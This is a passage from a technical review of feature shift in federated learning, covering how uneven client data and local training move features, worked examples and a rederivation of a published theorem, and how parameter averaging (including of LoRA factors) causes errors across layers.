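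As in the study by Luo and colleagues, the uneven split gave clients different amounts of data as well as different class mixes, so they also took different numbers of gradient steps. Each round included only five clients, so its result also depends on which clients were chosen.

Seo and colleagues also tested whether a different training procedure could reduce the shift without changing the data. They used gradient centralization, which, for each unit, subtracts the mean gradient of its incoming weights from each of those weights' gradients. Applying it during local training on uneven data raised CKA and brought the early layers close to their similarity under even data. Their full method, GC-Fed, centralizes the classifier's update at the server instead of during local training. This raised similarity in the classifier and the two layers before it.

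Feature shift therefore depends on how the clients train as well as on what data they have. The similarity may be higher because subtracting the mean never lengthens a gradient, so the clients may have moved less. But they didn't just learn more slowly, because with five of 200 clients per round and $\alpha = 0.1$, GC-Fed reached 69.9 percent accuracy, compared with 58.1 percent for FedAvg. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the figures were 64.2 and 45.1 percent.

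### How much of the shift comes from uneven data

In the early layers, uneven data probably cause most of the shift. Son and colleagues found that these layers remain similar across clients when the data are even, while Luo and colleagues found that they are less similar when the data are uneven. The late layers differ in both cases, but more with uneven data. The published experiments don't show what percentage of the shift comes from uneven data, because they use different networks, numbers of local steps and comparisons.

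Even within one experiment, CKA doesn't give a natural way to divide the shift between uneven data and other causes. Suppose the CKA of a late layer is 0.8 with even data and 0.6 with uneven data. The shortfall from 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so by that measure half of the shift would have occurred anyway. But CKA is also the cosine of an angle, and the angle rises from about 37 to 53 degrees. By that measure, the share is about 70 percent.

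Squared distance is easier to divide. Imagine repeating a client's local training many times from the same starting model, with its images in a different random order each time. Let $m_a(x)$ be the average of client $a$'s features for $x$ over these repetitions, and let $V_a(x)$ be the average squared distance of its features from $m_a(x)$. If the two clients' random orders are independent, the expected squared feature shift is

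$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_a(x)-f_b(x)\rVert^2=\lVert m_a(x)-m_b(x)\rVert^2+V_a(x)+V_b(x)$$

The two $V$ terms come from the random order of the images and would remain even if both clients had the same images. The distance between the averages comes from differences in the clients' data. This distance usually isn't zero even when the data is evenly distributed, because two random samples from the same distribution still contain different images.

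An experiment could separate these causes with three runs that use the same starting model, client sizes and number of local steps:

1. All clients have the same images in different random orders.
2. Each client has a different random sample with the same class mix.
3. The clients have uneven data.

The increase in squared distance from run 1 to run 2 would measure the effect of having different samples, and the increase from run 2 to run 3 would measure the effect of uneven data. The even-data experiments described above correspond to run 2, so they can't show how much of the remaining shift comes from the random order of training and how much comes from the clients having different images.

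More data should help with only one of these problems. As clients collect more images, random samples from the same distribution become more alike, so the shift due to sampling should shrink. But a client that never sees half of the classes will still be missing them, no matter how many images it collects.

For a method that tries to reduce feature shift, the similarity between clients with even data is a more reasonable target than a CKA of 1. Seo and colleagues use this target, treating FedAvg on even data as the ideal reference. Pushing similarity higher could suppress harmless differences that arise in ordinary training. Son and colleagues make a similar argument for not aligning the late layers, and their method aligns only the first two.

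## Why local training moves the features

The extractor uses the same parameters for every input, so when a client adjusts them to classify its own images better, it also changes the features of photographs it has never seen. Two clients with different images make different adjustments, so their extractors come to give the same photograph different features. For small updates, the size and direction of this difference follow from the chain rule.

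### From parameter updates to features

Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the extractor at the start of a round. It is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per extractor parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that feature of $x$ changes with that parameter. If client $a$'s training changes the extractor's parameters by a small amount $u_a$, then

$$f_a(x) \approx f_g(x) + J(x)\,u_a$$

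where $f_g$ is the extractor the server sent out. The same holds for client $b$, and subtracting gives the feature shift:

$$f_a(x)-f_b(x)\approx J(x)\,(u_a-u_b)$$

The input $x$ does not have to be in either client's data. The shift is zero if both clients make the same update, or if their updates differ only in ways that don't affect the features of $x$. The approximation is exact when the extractor is a single matrix. For a deep network, its error grows roughly with the square of the update size.

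The same reasoning may explain why the layer-by-layer CKA studies found that similarity falls with depth. Two clients' outputs from a layer can differ because the layer received different inputs or because its weights differ. A deeper layer receives the differences from the layers before it and adds its own. But a layer can also shrink the differences it receives, so they don't have to grow.

### What one gradient step does to a feature

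The update $u_a$ depends on the loss. With feature vector $h=f(x)$, the classifier gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c=\frac{\exp(\varphi_c\cdot h)}{\sum_k\exp(\varphi_k\cdot h)}$$

and the usual loss for an image of class $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Gradient descent on this loss moves $h$ in the direction

$$\varphi_y-\sum_c p_c\,\varphi_c=\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,(\varphi_y-\varphi_c)$$

Local training pulls an image's feature vector toward the weight vector of the image's own class and away from the probability-weighted mean of all the class weight vectors. The pull weakens as the model becomes more confident in the correct class, because the wrong classes have less probability.

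A client can't move features directly. It changes parameters, and these affect other images too. After one step of size $\eta$ on $N$ training images $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, the features of $x$ change by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}J(x)J(x_n)^\top\Big(\varphi_{y_n}-\sum_c p_c(x_n)\,\varphi_c\Big)$$

*How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent formula for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new task. The formula applies to a federated round because each client in effect fine-tunes the global model. The matrix $J(x)J(x_n)^\top$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the features of $x$ and $x_n$ depend on the same parameters. A training image has the most influence on inputs that the network processes similarly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares the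 whole expression to a force that starts from the prediction error and is then shaped by the similarity between inputs.

Ren and colleagues call the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities "energy". They show, under some approximations, that the average distance the features move is at most a constant times the average energy at the start of fine-tuning. The bound is loose, but it agrees with their experiments, in which features moved less when the classifier had trained for longer on frozen features beforehand. Some energy remains even at perfect accuracy, because the predicted probability of the correct label never quite reaches 1.

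In federated learning, this means a client should move the features most when the global model predicts poorly on its images. It also helps explain why feature shift can persist after the global model converges, as Zhou and colleagues measured. The clients still have prediction errors on their own images, and local training on these errors moves the features in different directions.

### An example with two clients

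Suppose each input and each feature vector has two numbers, and the extractor is a 2×2 matrix $W$, so that $f(x)=Wx$. At the start of the round, both $W$ and the classifier are the identity matrix, so the class weight vectors are $\varphi_1=(1,0)$ and $\varphi_2=(0,1)$. Client A has one image, $(1,0)$, of class 1. Client B has one image, $(0,1)$, of class 2. Each client takes one gradient step of size 1 on $W$ and keeps the classifier fixed.

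Client A's image has features $(1,0)$ and therefore scores 1 and 0. The probabilities are $e/(e+1)=0.73$ for class 1 and 0.27 for class 2, so the pull on the features is $0.27\,(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)=(0.27,-0.27)$. Client B's pull is the mirror image, $(-0.27,0.27)$. The new extractors are

$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}1.27&0\\-0.27&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.27\\0&1.27\end{pmatrix}$$

For an extractor of this kind, local training moves a probe input's features by the client's pull times the inner product of the probe input and the client's training image.

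| Probe input | Features at A | Features at B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.27, 0.73) | (0.73, 1.27) | 0.76 |
| (1, 0) | (1.27, −0.27) | (1, 0) | 0.38 |
| (1, −1) | (1.27, −1.27) | (1.27, −1.27) | 0 |

Neither client trained on $(1,1)$, yet their features for it now differ by 0.76. The features for $(1,-1)$ changed identically at both clients, so that input shows no feature shift.

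The average of $W_A$ and $W_B$ maps $(1,1)$ to $(1,1)$, as the model would after one step on both images together. A feature shift after a single step therefore does not mean the averaged model is wrong.

### Local epochs and learning rate

Averaging no longer matches training on the pooled data once clients take more than one step. *CovFedAvg* (2026), a paper on selecting models in federated learning, bounds how far local training can take client $k$ from a model trained on everyone's data for the same number of steps. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference between the client's gradient and the pooled gradient along the pooled model's path, and let $L$ limit how quickly the client's gradient changes as the parameters move. After $s$ steps, the distance between the two models' parameters is at most

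$$\frac{\delta_k}{L}\big[(1+\eta L)^s-1\big]$$

The distance between two clients is at most the sum of their bounds. With $\eta L=0.01$, going from 20 steps to 240 makes the bound 45 times as large. The bound is a worst case, and the actual distance may grow much more slowly because a client stops moving once it reaches an optimum for its own data.

For small learning rates, $(1+\eta L)^s$ is close to $e^{\eta L s}$, so the bound depends on the learning rate and the number of steps mainly through their product. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the bound nearly unchanged. The number of local epochs is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of data each client has.

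Steps on small batches also add random noise. *Who Trains Matters* (2026), a study of which clients take part in training, bounds the expected squared distance of a client from its starting point after $k$ steps by

$$16\,\eta^2\big(k^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2+k\,\sigma^2\big)$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient at the start and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to the choice of batch. The bound holds for sufficiently small steps. Its square root grows in proportion to $k$ because of the gradient, which keeps pointing in a similar direction, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$ because of the noise, which partly cancels. Going from 25 steps to 100 multiplies these contributions by 4 and by 2. Longer local training should therefore increase the share of feature shift that comes from differences in data, as opposed to the random order of the images.

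Zhou and colleagues found that every method they tested on CIFAR-10 became less accurate as the number of local epochs rose. This is consistent with a growing feature shift, but accuracy can fall for other reasons too.

### Missing classes

Clients usually train the classifier along with the extractor. *MAP* (2024), a method for clients that lack some classes, writes the update of class $c$'s weight vector as a pull and a push:

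$$\varphi_c\leftarrow\varphi_c+\eta\sum_{n:\,y_n=c}(1-p_c(x_n))\,h_n-\eta\sum_{n:\,y_n\neq c}p_c(x_n)\,h_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the feature vector of training image $x_n$. Images of class $c$ pull the vector for class $c$ toward their features, and all other images push it away from theirs. If a client has no images of class $c$, only the push remains. The vectors for the classes the client does have are also affected, because fewer other classes push on them.

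In the two-client example, training the classifier for the same step would give client A the weight vectors $(1.27,0)$ and $(-0.27,1)$, and client B $(1,-0.27)$ and $(0,1.27)$. The clients then disagree about both classes, although each has seen only one. This happens because softmax probabilities sum to 1, so raising one class's probability lowers the others'. *OvA-LP* (2025) identifies this coupling between classes as a source of extra gradient variance under label skew.

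Missing classes also affect the extractor. If a client has no images of a class, training there doesn't pull any features toward that class's weight vector, but the features of that class still move if its images resemble the client's own. Training on many images of dogs and none of cats would probably move the features of cats toward the weight vector for dogs. This could explain why Guo and colleagues found that a client's features for missing classes overlapped with those for the classes it held. They state the overlap as a proposition but support it with experiments instead of a proof.

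### Input shift

Clients with the same classes can also move features differently. Suppose clients A and B start from the earlier identity extractor and classifier, and each has one image of class 1, $(1,0)$ for client A and $(0.6,0.8)$ for client B. Both clients pull their image's features toward the same weight vector. After one step of size 1, client A still maps the probe input $(0,1)$ to $(0,1)$, because the probe is orthogonal to its training image. Client B maps the probe to about $(0.44,0.56)$, which is 0.62 away from client A's output.

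Label skew and input shift therefore affect different parts of the formula. Label skew changes which weight vectors the images' features are pulled toward and how often. Input shift changes $J(x_n)$, and so changes which other inputs each pull affects. It also changes the prediction errors, since the global model may do better on one client's photographs than on another's sketches.

### The proposed feedback loop

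Zhou and colleagues argue that feature shift and classifier divergence reinforce each other in a "vicious cycle". Uneven data make the clients' classifier updates diverge, the diverged classifiers make the features less consistent across clients, and the inconsistent features make the classifiers diverge further. They support each part with a lemma and a theorem.

**Uneven data make classifier updates diverge.** Lemma 1 averages the pull and push on a weight vector within each class, then subtracts client $b$'s update from client $a$'s. It assumes both clients have the same number of images. It also replaces the average product of probability and feature vector with the product of their averages, which is reasonable if images of the same class get similar features and probabilities.

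Theorem 1 applies this to uneven data. For label skew, it assumes that the clients have the same images of any class they share, with the same features and probabilities. If both clients have class $c$, their pulls on $\varphi_c$ are equal, but the pushes from their other classes differ. If only one client has the class, only that client pulls on $\varphi_c$. If neither has it, the pushes still differ. Under input shift, the clients' images of a class have different mean features even when the extractor is the same, so their updates differ.

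The proofs don't rule out that these differences cancel exactly. Their argument is that exact cancellation would take an unlikely coincidence, which is convincing for real data. *No Fear of Classifier Biases* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2023) supports this part of the argument with measurements on CIFAR-10, where the cosine similarity between clients' classifiers was lower when the label skew was stronger.

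**Diverged classifiers push features apart.** Lemma 2 compares how two clients update the mean features of the same class. Let $p_{a,k}$ be the average probability that client $a$'s model gives class $k$ on images of class $c$. The difference between the two feature updates is

$$\Delta h_c=\eta\Big[\Big(\varphi_{a,c}-\sum_k p_{a,k}\,\varphi_{a,k}\Big)-\Big(\varphi_{b,c}-\sum_k p_{b,k}\,\varphi_{b,k}\Big)\Big]$$

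Theorem 2 assumes that the clients have equally many images of class $c$ and that their models give those images the same probabilities, $p_{a,k}=p_{b,k}=p_k$. Writing $\delta_k=\varphi_{a,k}-\varphi_{b,k}$ for the difference between the clients' weight vectors, Lemma 2 becomes

$$\Delta h_c=\eta\Big(\delta_c-\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k\Big)$$

The published theorem instead has $-\eta\,\delta_c+\sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$. Both signs are reversed, and the step size multiplies only one of the two terms. A simple check shows that the rederived formula is right. Adding the same vector $v$ to all of client $a$'s weight vectors changes every class score by the same amount, so the probabilities and the gradient with respect to the features stay the same, and $\Delta h_c$ should be zero. The rederived formula gives $\eta(v-v)=0$, while the published one gives $(1-\eta)v$.

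The published theorem also uses one symbol for both the difference between classifier *updates* in Lemma 1 and the difference between classifier *weights* in Lemma 2. The two differences are equal only after one step from a common start. Later in the round, the weight difference is the sum of all the update differences so far.

### Whether the loop is proved

The two lemmas relate classifier differences to feature differences within a step. Zhou and colleagues don't follow the differences over several steps or show that they grow, so they haven't proved a loop. The rederived formula does give one in a special case. Suppose both clients have equally many images of two classes, and their models always give the wrong class probability $p$. Let $e$ be the difference between the clients in the vector from the class 2 mean to the class 1 mean, and let $d=\delta_1-\delta_2$. Combining the lemmas,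 one step changes these to

$$e+2\eta p\,d\qquad\text{and}\qquad d+\eta p\,e$$

If $e$ and $d$ point the same way, each makes the other larger. If they point in opposite directions, both shrink at first. The sign in Theorem 2 matters here because, if it were reversed, a classifier difference would reduce a feature difference pointing the same way.

Once the two differences have settled into a fixed ratio, they grow by a factor of at most about $1+\sqrt2\,\eta p$ per step. With $\eta=0.1$, that is about 4 percent per step when $p=0.3$ and 0.14 percent when $p=0.01$. The loop should therefore be strongest when the models still make large errors. The calculation assumes that the probabilities stay fixed and are equal at both clients, which is not the case in real training.

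Because the probabilities also change, diverging classifiers can even produce a smaller feature shift than a shared classifier. In the example where each client has a single class, a second step increases the distance at $(1,1)$ from 0.76 to 1.26 if the clients keep the original shared classifier, but only to 1.11 if they train their classifiers as well. The weight vectors move further apart, which strengthens the pull, but the probability of the wrong class falls from 0.18 to 0.10, which weakens it by more.

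The example also conflicts with the order of events in the proposed cycle, because the features at $(1,1)$ separated by 0.76 while both clients still had identical classifiers. Lemma 2 does not account for this separation because it assumes that the features of each class can move independently, which leaves out how one image's gradient changes another image's features. Equal probabilities are also an awkward assumption for a theory of divergence, since models with different features and classifiers usually give different probabilities.

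When clients train on different data, their feature extractors and classifiers diverge at the same time, and each divergence then affects the other. Giving all clients the same fixed classifier, as Li and colleagues do, removes the effect of diverging classifiers, but the data still affect each extractor directly.

### An indirect test

*Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* offers some evidence that weight differences in one part of the network cause other parts to diverge. During training, each layer receives the error signal through the weights of the layer above. The paper gives an upper bound on how much two clients' updates to a layer can differ. The bound adds up, over the local steps, the differences in the error signals at the layer above, in that layer's weights, and in the inputs to the layer being updated.

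FLFA sends the error signal backward through the global model's weights instead of the client's own. It does this in one selected layer per round, rescaling the global weights to match the length of the local ones. The clients still use their own weights to compute features and predictions. If differences between the clients' weights help make their updates diverge, sharing the weights used in the backward pass should keep the updates closer together.

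The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, with ten clients per round. The mean distance between client updates and their average fell consistently, especially after the early rounds, and FedAvg's accuracy rose from 65.8 to 67.3 percent. Replacing the global weights with a fixed random matrix lowered accuracy to 64.0 percent, so the backward weights also need to resemble the ones the clients use. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't directly show a loop between features and classifiers, because it measures how parameters move, not which features the clients give the same inputs.

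### Optimizer and participation effects

Fang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Aware Federated Learning*, consider momentum in the optimizer and uneven client participation as further causes. They define feature drift as the deviation of a feature vector from an optimal one, and analyze it by comparing a realistic system with an ideal one in which all clients have balanced data of equal size and take part in every round. Feature drift differs from feature shift between clients, because all client models could give an input the same feature vector and that vector could still be far from the optimal one.

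Their Theorem 1 splits the classifier weights in the feature gradient into the weights the server sent and the changes local training has made since. The printed formula includes only one class's weight vector and sums the errors of the whole batch, but the gradient for a single feature vector should include every class's weight vector and only that image's error. The split into server weights and local changes is still valid.

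With momentum, each step repeats a fraction $\mu$ of the previous one, so a batch keeps influencing the model after the client has processed it. Theorem 3 shows that after $e$ steps, the gradient from batch $j$ has a total weight of

$$\frac{1-\mu^{\,e+1-j}}{1-\mu}$$

With a momentum coefficient of $\mu=0.9$ and five local steps, the first batch's gradient has a weight of 4.1 in the total update, and the fifth's has a weight of 1. If two clients' early batches contain different classes, momentum gives that difference more weight.

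Clients that participate more often have more influence on the global model, as Theorem 2 of the paper describes. In ordinary FedAvg, all clients in a round receive the same global model, so uneven participation can't create feature shift at the start of the round. It can increase the shift that develops during local training, because the global model will probably predict the classes of rarely included clients badly, and larger errors move the features more. In an asynchronous system, where the server doesn't wait for slow clients, two clients may also start from different versions of the global model, so their features can differ before either takes a training step.

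Fang and colleagues combine these influences in a causal graph, where a feature vector has one component that stays the same across clients' data distributions and two that come from the local and global optimizers. They estimate the directions of the optimizer components from the parameters and momentum, then subtract those components. The method assumes this graph, and the experiments don't establish it. Any vector can be split into a part along chosen directions and a remainder, so the split doesn't show that the remainder is the same for every client.

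The experiments measure accuracy, not distances between features. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, the proposed method reached 67.3 percent accuracy in the most skewed setting, while FedAvg reached 41.7 percent. FedAvg reached 45.6 percent with milder label skew and 43.6 percent with more frequent communication. Over the ranges tested, greater label skew therefore reduced FedAvg's accuracy about twice as much as less frequent communication did, although the two changes have no common scale.

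## What averaging does to features that have shifted

At the end of a round, the server averages the clients' parameters, not their features or class scores. A useful comparison for the averaged model is a committee, which passes an input through every client's model and averages the scores. If the averaged model gave the same scores as the committee, averaging the parameters would add no error of its own. When the extractor is a single matrix, the difference between their scores has an exact formula.

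### The covariance identity

Let client $i$ have extractor $W_i$, classifier $V_i$ (one row per class) and weight $p_i$, with the weights summing to 1. Its scores for an input $x$ are $V_iW_ix$. The server computes the averages $\bar W=\sum_i p_iW_i$ and $\bar V=\sum_i p_iV_i$. Multiplying out the clients' deviations from these averages gives

$$\sum_i p_i(V_i-\bar V)(W_i-\bar W)=\sum_i p_iV_iW_i-\bar V\bar W-\bar V\bar W+\bar V\bar W$$

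Two of the last three terms cancel, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\sum_i p_iV_iW_i}_{\text{committee}}-\underbrace{\bar V\bar W}_{\text{averaged model}}=\sum_i p_i(V_i-\bar V)(W_i-\bar W)$$

The right-hand side has the form of a covariance between classifiers and extractors. With two clients, the difference in scores for an input $x$ is

$$p_a\,p_b\,(V_a-V_b)\big(f_a(x)-f_b(x)\big)$$

The last factor, the feature shift, causes an averaging error only if the two classifiers give different weights to the direction in which the features moved apart. If all clients have the same classifier, the error is zero however large the shift is, which is one reason some methods fix the classifier in advance.

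The error can also be zero when both parts differ. In the earlier example where each client has one image of its own class and trains its extractor and classifier for one step, the two clients' features of $(1,1)$ are 0.76 apart, with a difference of $(0.54,-0.54)$. The rows of $V_A-V_B$ are $(0.27,0.27)$ and $(-0.27,-0.27)$. Both give zero when multiplied by that difference, so the averaged model matches the committee exactly on this input.

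Because the error is a product of two differences, halving both reduces it to a quarter. Shorter local training should therefore reduce the averaging error faster than it reduces the feature shift.

Zero error doesn't guarantee a good model, because the committee itself may be poor. If two clients with the same classifier compute opposite scores for every input, the committee and the averaged model both output zero.

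### Two correct models that average to zero

The worst case in the linear setting needs only two inputs and two hidden units. Client A has

$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_A=(1,-1)$$

and client B has the same model with its hidden units swapped:

$$W_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_B=(-1,1)$$

Both models compute $x_1-x_2$, and CKA between their features is 1 because the features differ only in their order. With equal weights, the averages are

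$$\bar W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar V=(0,0)$$

| Model | Features of (3, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Client B | (1, 3) | 2 |
| Averaged model | (2, 2) | 0 |

The identity gives the same result. The error is $\tfrac14(2,-2)(W_A-W_B)=(1,-1)$, which is the entire function both clients had learned. Replacing the classifier wouldn't help, because both averaged features equal the mean of the two inputs and no longer contain their difference.

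With unequal weights, the averaged model's score is $(p_a-p_b)^2(x_1-x_2)$. If client A has three quarters of the data, this is a quarter of the correct score. The sign is still right, so a classifier that uses only the sign would make no mistakes.

As *REPAIR* explains, the units of any ordinary network can be reordered in this way. Large reorderings are unlikely in federated learning because the clients start from the same model. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023), which repeatedly averages a group of networks during training, tried matching the units before each averaging step and found no benefit. It attributes this to the frequent averaging, which already keeps the units in matching positions.

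### The same error in LoRA

Federated fine-tuning of language models produces an error of almost exactly this linear form. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$ to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few parameters. If the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, the covariance identity applies with $B$ in place of $V$ and $A$ in place of $W$. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, write it in terms of pairs of clients. For $N$ clients with equal weights,

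$$\frac1N\sum_i B_iA_i-\bar B\bar A=\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j}(B_i-B_j)(A_i-A_j)$$

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (Gupta, Shanker and Sethi, 2026) expands $\bar B\bar A$ instead. The expansion contains products such as $B_1A_2$, which combine one client's $B$ with another's $A$ and don't correspond to any client's model. These products aren't harmful in themselves, although the paper describes them as the source of the problem. If ten equally weighted clients had identical factors, such products would make up nine tenths of $\bar B\bar A$, and the error would be zero. The pairwise form is more informative because it contains only the differences between clients.

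The *FedRot-LoRA* experiments tested coordinate mismatch directly. After local training, each client applied its own random rotation $R$ to its factors and sent $BR$ and $R^\top A$ to the server. The rotation cancels in the product, so no client's model changed. The averaged model scored close to chance, with 31.8 percent on MNLI, a language task with three possible answers, and 54.1 percent on SST-2, which has two. With three clients and no added rotations, ordinary averaging reached 86.6 and 95.3 percent. Ordinary clients' factors must therefore be much better aligned than randomly rotated ones, probably because all clients start each round from the same factors.

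Client models don't always stay aligned well enough for ordinary averaging. With 50 clients, it reached only 67.3 percent accuracy on MNLI, compared with 85.9 percent when clients rotated their factors toward the previous global ones before averaging. With three clients, rotation improved accuracy by only one percentage point, although it reduced the measured averaging error by a factor of about 27. A large relative reduction in the error may matter little if the error was already small. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) points out that such rotations generally don't remove the error completely, and *CFLoRA* (2026) notes that the error compounds over successive rounds.

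Freezing $A$ and training only $B$ makes averaging exact, just as a common classifier does. But the clients then have fewer parameters to adapt, and this loss of flexibility can outweigh the benefit of exact averaging. In the comparison by Zhang, Kim and colleagues, this approach scored an average of 84.5 percent over five language tasks with three clients, compared with 87.1 percent for ordinary averaging. With 50 clients, the two were nearly equal.

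### What nonlinear layers add

With a nonlinear extractor, the features of the averaged extractor, $f_{\text{avg}}(x)$, usually differ from the average of the clients' features, $\bar f(x)=\sum_i p_if_i(x)$. The averaging error then has two parts:

$$\sum_i p_i(V_i-\bar V)\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)+\bar V\big(\bar f(x)-f_{\text{avg}}(x)\big)$$

A common classifier removes the first part but not the second. Suppose the extractor has a single feature, $\max(0,wx)$, with $w=1$ at one client and $w=-1$ at the other. For $x=1$, the clients' features are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. But the averaged weight is 0, so the averaged model's feature is 0, and its score is wrong even if both clients have the same classifier.

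The second part can also appear without an activation function. If the extractor has two linear layers, their weights multiply each other, so averaging each layer separately produces the same kind of error inside the extractor.

Averaging can fail even when there is no feature shift. Two clients whose units are swapped only in an early layer can still have identical final features, so measuring only the last layer would not reveal the mismatch. Averaging combines mismatched units in the early layer, so $f_{\text{avg}}(x)$ can be far from the features both clients produce.

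The second part is small when the updates are small. The earlier approximation, that a parameter update $u$ changes a feature by $J(x)u$, also applies to the averaged update. Under this approximation, $f_{\text{avg}}(x)$ equals $\bar f(x)$, and the actual difference between them grows with the square of the update size.

In deep networks, errors from many layers can add up. *REPAIR* describes one form of this, called variance collapse. When two separately trained networks are averaged, the hidden units' activations in the resulting network vary less across inputs the deeper the layer, until deep units are nearly constant. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) reports that generalization gets worse as the collapse increases.

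Variance falls because the two networks' features are not perfectly correlated. Suppose a unit receives the same inputs in both networks, and its weighted sums have equal variance and correlation $\rho$. Averaging the weights averages these sums, which multiplies the variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the unit keeps 90 percent of its variance. If ten layers in a row each kept 90 percent and nothing restored the scale, about 35 percent would remain. Client models in a federated round are probably more highly correlated than separately trained networks, so averaging should reduce their variance less.

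### Averaged image classifiers on the clients' own data

In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how averaging affects the features at each layer of image classifiers. They gave each client images in one style, so the inputs shifted across clients while the set of classes stayed the same.

| Dataset | Clients | Classes | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-Five | Five collections of digits | 10 | A small convolutional network and two ResNets |
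| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | VGG13, three ResNets and a vision transformer |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 10 of the original 345 | As for PACS |

Training used FedAvg for 50 rounds. In each round, every client made ten passes over its 500 training images in batches of 64, or about 80 gradient steps. Most networks started from random weights, and each experiment ran three times.

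One experiment compared each client's model just before averaging with the averaged model, using that client's own images. On every dataset and with every network, the averaged model was less accurate than the client's model on both training and test images. Throughout the 50 rounds, accuracy recovered during local training and fell again at the next averaging step.

The slides for *Why Go Full?*, a project on updating only part of the network, also report that the gradient's size jumps after each averaging step. Larger prediction errors produce larger gradients, so the two observations are consistent. They also suggest that averaging contributes to the next round's feature shift, because a client changes its features more when the model it receives makes larger errors on its images.

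The accuracy drop is not a direct measure of the averaging error. Let $s_a$ be client $a$'s scores, $\bar s$ the committee's and $s_{\text{avg}}$ the averaged model's. Then

$$s_a-s_{\text{avg}}=(s_a-\bar s)+(\bar s-s_{\text{avg}})$$

The first bracket is the change from a specialist in one style to a committee that mostly learned from other styles. The second is the averaging error. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the committee, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop comes from each. On the training images, some of the drop could also come from losing what the client had memorized about its 500 examples.

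### Looser classes and a weaker fit to the next layer

Zhu and colleagues measured how tightly images of the same class cluster by dividing the variance of features within classes by the total variance. A value near 0 means that features vary much less within a class than across the whole dataset. They also divided the variance between class means by the total variance.

The within-class share of total variance fell during training and was lower in deeper layers. Averaging raised it and lowered the between-class share. These two changes are hardly separate pieces of evidence, because the paper splits total variance into these two parts, so one share must fall when the other rises.

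The within-class share can rise because the clusters spread out or because the class means move closer together. If two class means lie at −2 and 2 on a line and each class has a variance of 1, the within-class share is $1/(1+4)$, or 0.2. If the means move to −1 and 1 and the class variances stay the same, the share rises to 0.5. Either way, the classes become harder to separate relative to the overall spread. The total variance can fall while the within-class share rises, so the result is compatible with variance collapse.

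Averaging also lowered the stable rank of the features within each class, after it had risen during training. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so it is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary substantially.

Averaging also weakened the fit between features and the next layer, most strongly at the classifier. Zhu and colleagues measured this fit as the average cosine of the angles between two subspaces, one spanned by the mean features of the classes and the other by the input directions the next layer responds to most strongly. The measure is 1 if the class means lie entirely within the second subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular to it.

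This measure doesn't depend on whether each class mean matches the right weight vector. Swapping the classifier's weight vectors for cats and dogs would leave the subspace unchanged but make the model confuse the two animals. A drop in the measure shows that the classifier has become less suited to the features, but accuracy could collapse without such a drop.

### Damage that accumulates with depth

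The within-class share increased relatively more in deeper layers, especially in the features that enter the classifier. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to accumulation, because each averaged layer receives features that earlier layers have already disturbed. They also found that early layers settled before deeper ones during training.

The relative change measure probably exaggerates the effect of depth, because deeper layers start with lower within-class shares. It divides the difference between the values before and after averaging by their sum, so the same absolute damage looks worse in a layer with a lower starting share. If an early layer's share rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the relative change is about 7 percent, but if a deep layer's share rises from 0.1 to 0.2, it is 33 percent.

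Feature distances are separate evidence that the shift accumulates through the layers. In a ResNet50 trained on DomainNet, the distance between the client's features and the averaged model's features for the same images grew with depth. The distance between the two models' parameters shrank with depth, except at the classifier, where it was larger. Parameter distances were also much smaller than feature distances.

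From this, Zhu and colleagues suggest that client drift may not be the root cause of the accuracy drop. That conclusion goes too far, because the features of the same image can differ only if the parameters or the normalization layers' stored statistics differ. The results do show that the parameter distance in a layer is a poor guide to the damage there.

Batch normalization could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Its stored means and variances depend on each client's image style, and their average may not suit any one client. But it can't be the only cause, because accuracy also dropped for the vision transformer, which uses layer normalization and so calculates its statistics separately for each input.

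### What makes the damage larger or smaller

On DomainNet, Zhu and colleagues varied the number of local epochs per round while fixing the total at 100 or 500. With more epochs per round, a client's classes formed tighter clusters before averaging, and the relative change after averaging was larger. This agrees with the identity, since longer local training gives extractors and classifiers more time to move apart. Some of the increase may again come from the lower starting share.

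**Residual connections** add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the block's weights. When the researchers removed them from ResNet18 and ResNet34, averaging changed the feature measures more, particularly early in training. They attribute this to the connections carrying less disturbed features from early layers to later ones. But networks without residual connections also train differently, so the two versions may have been at different stages of learning at the same round.

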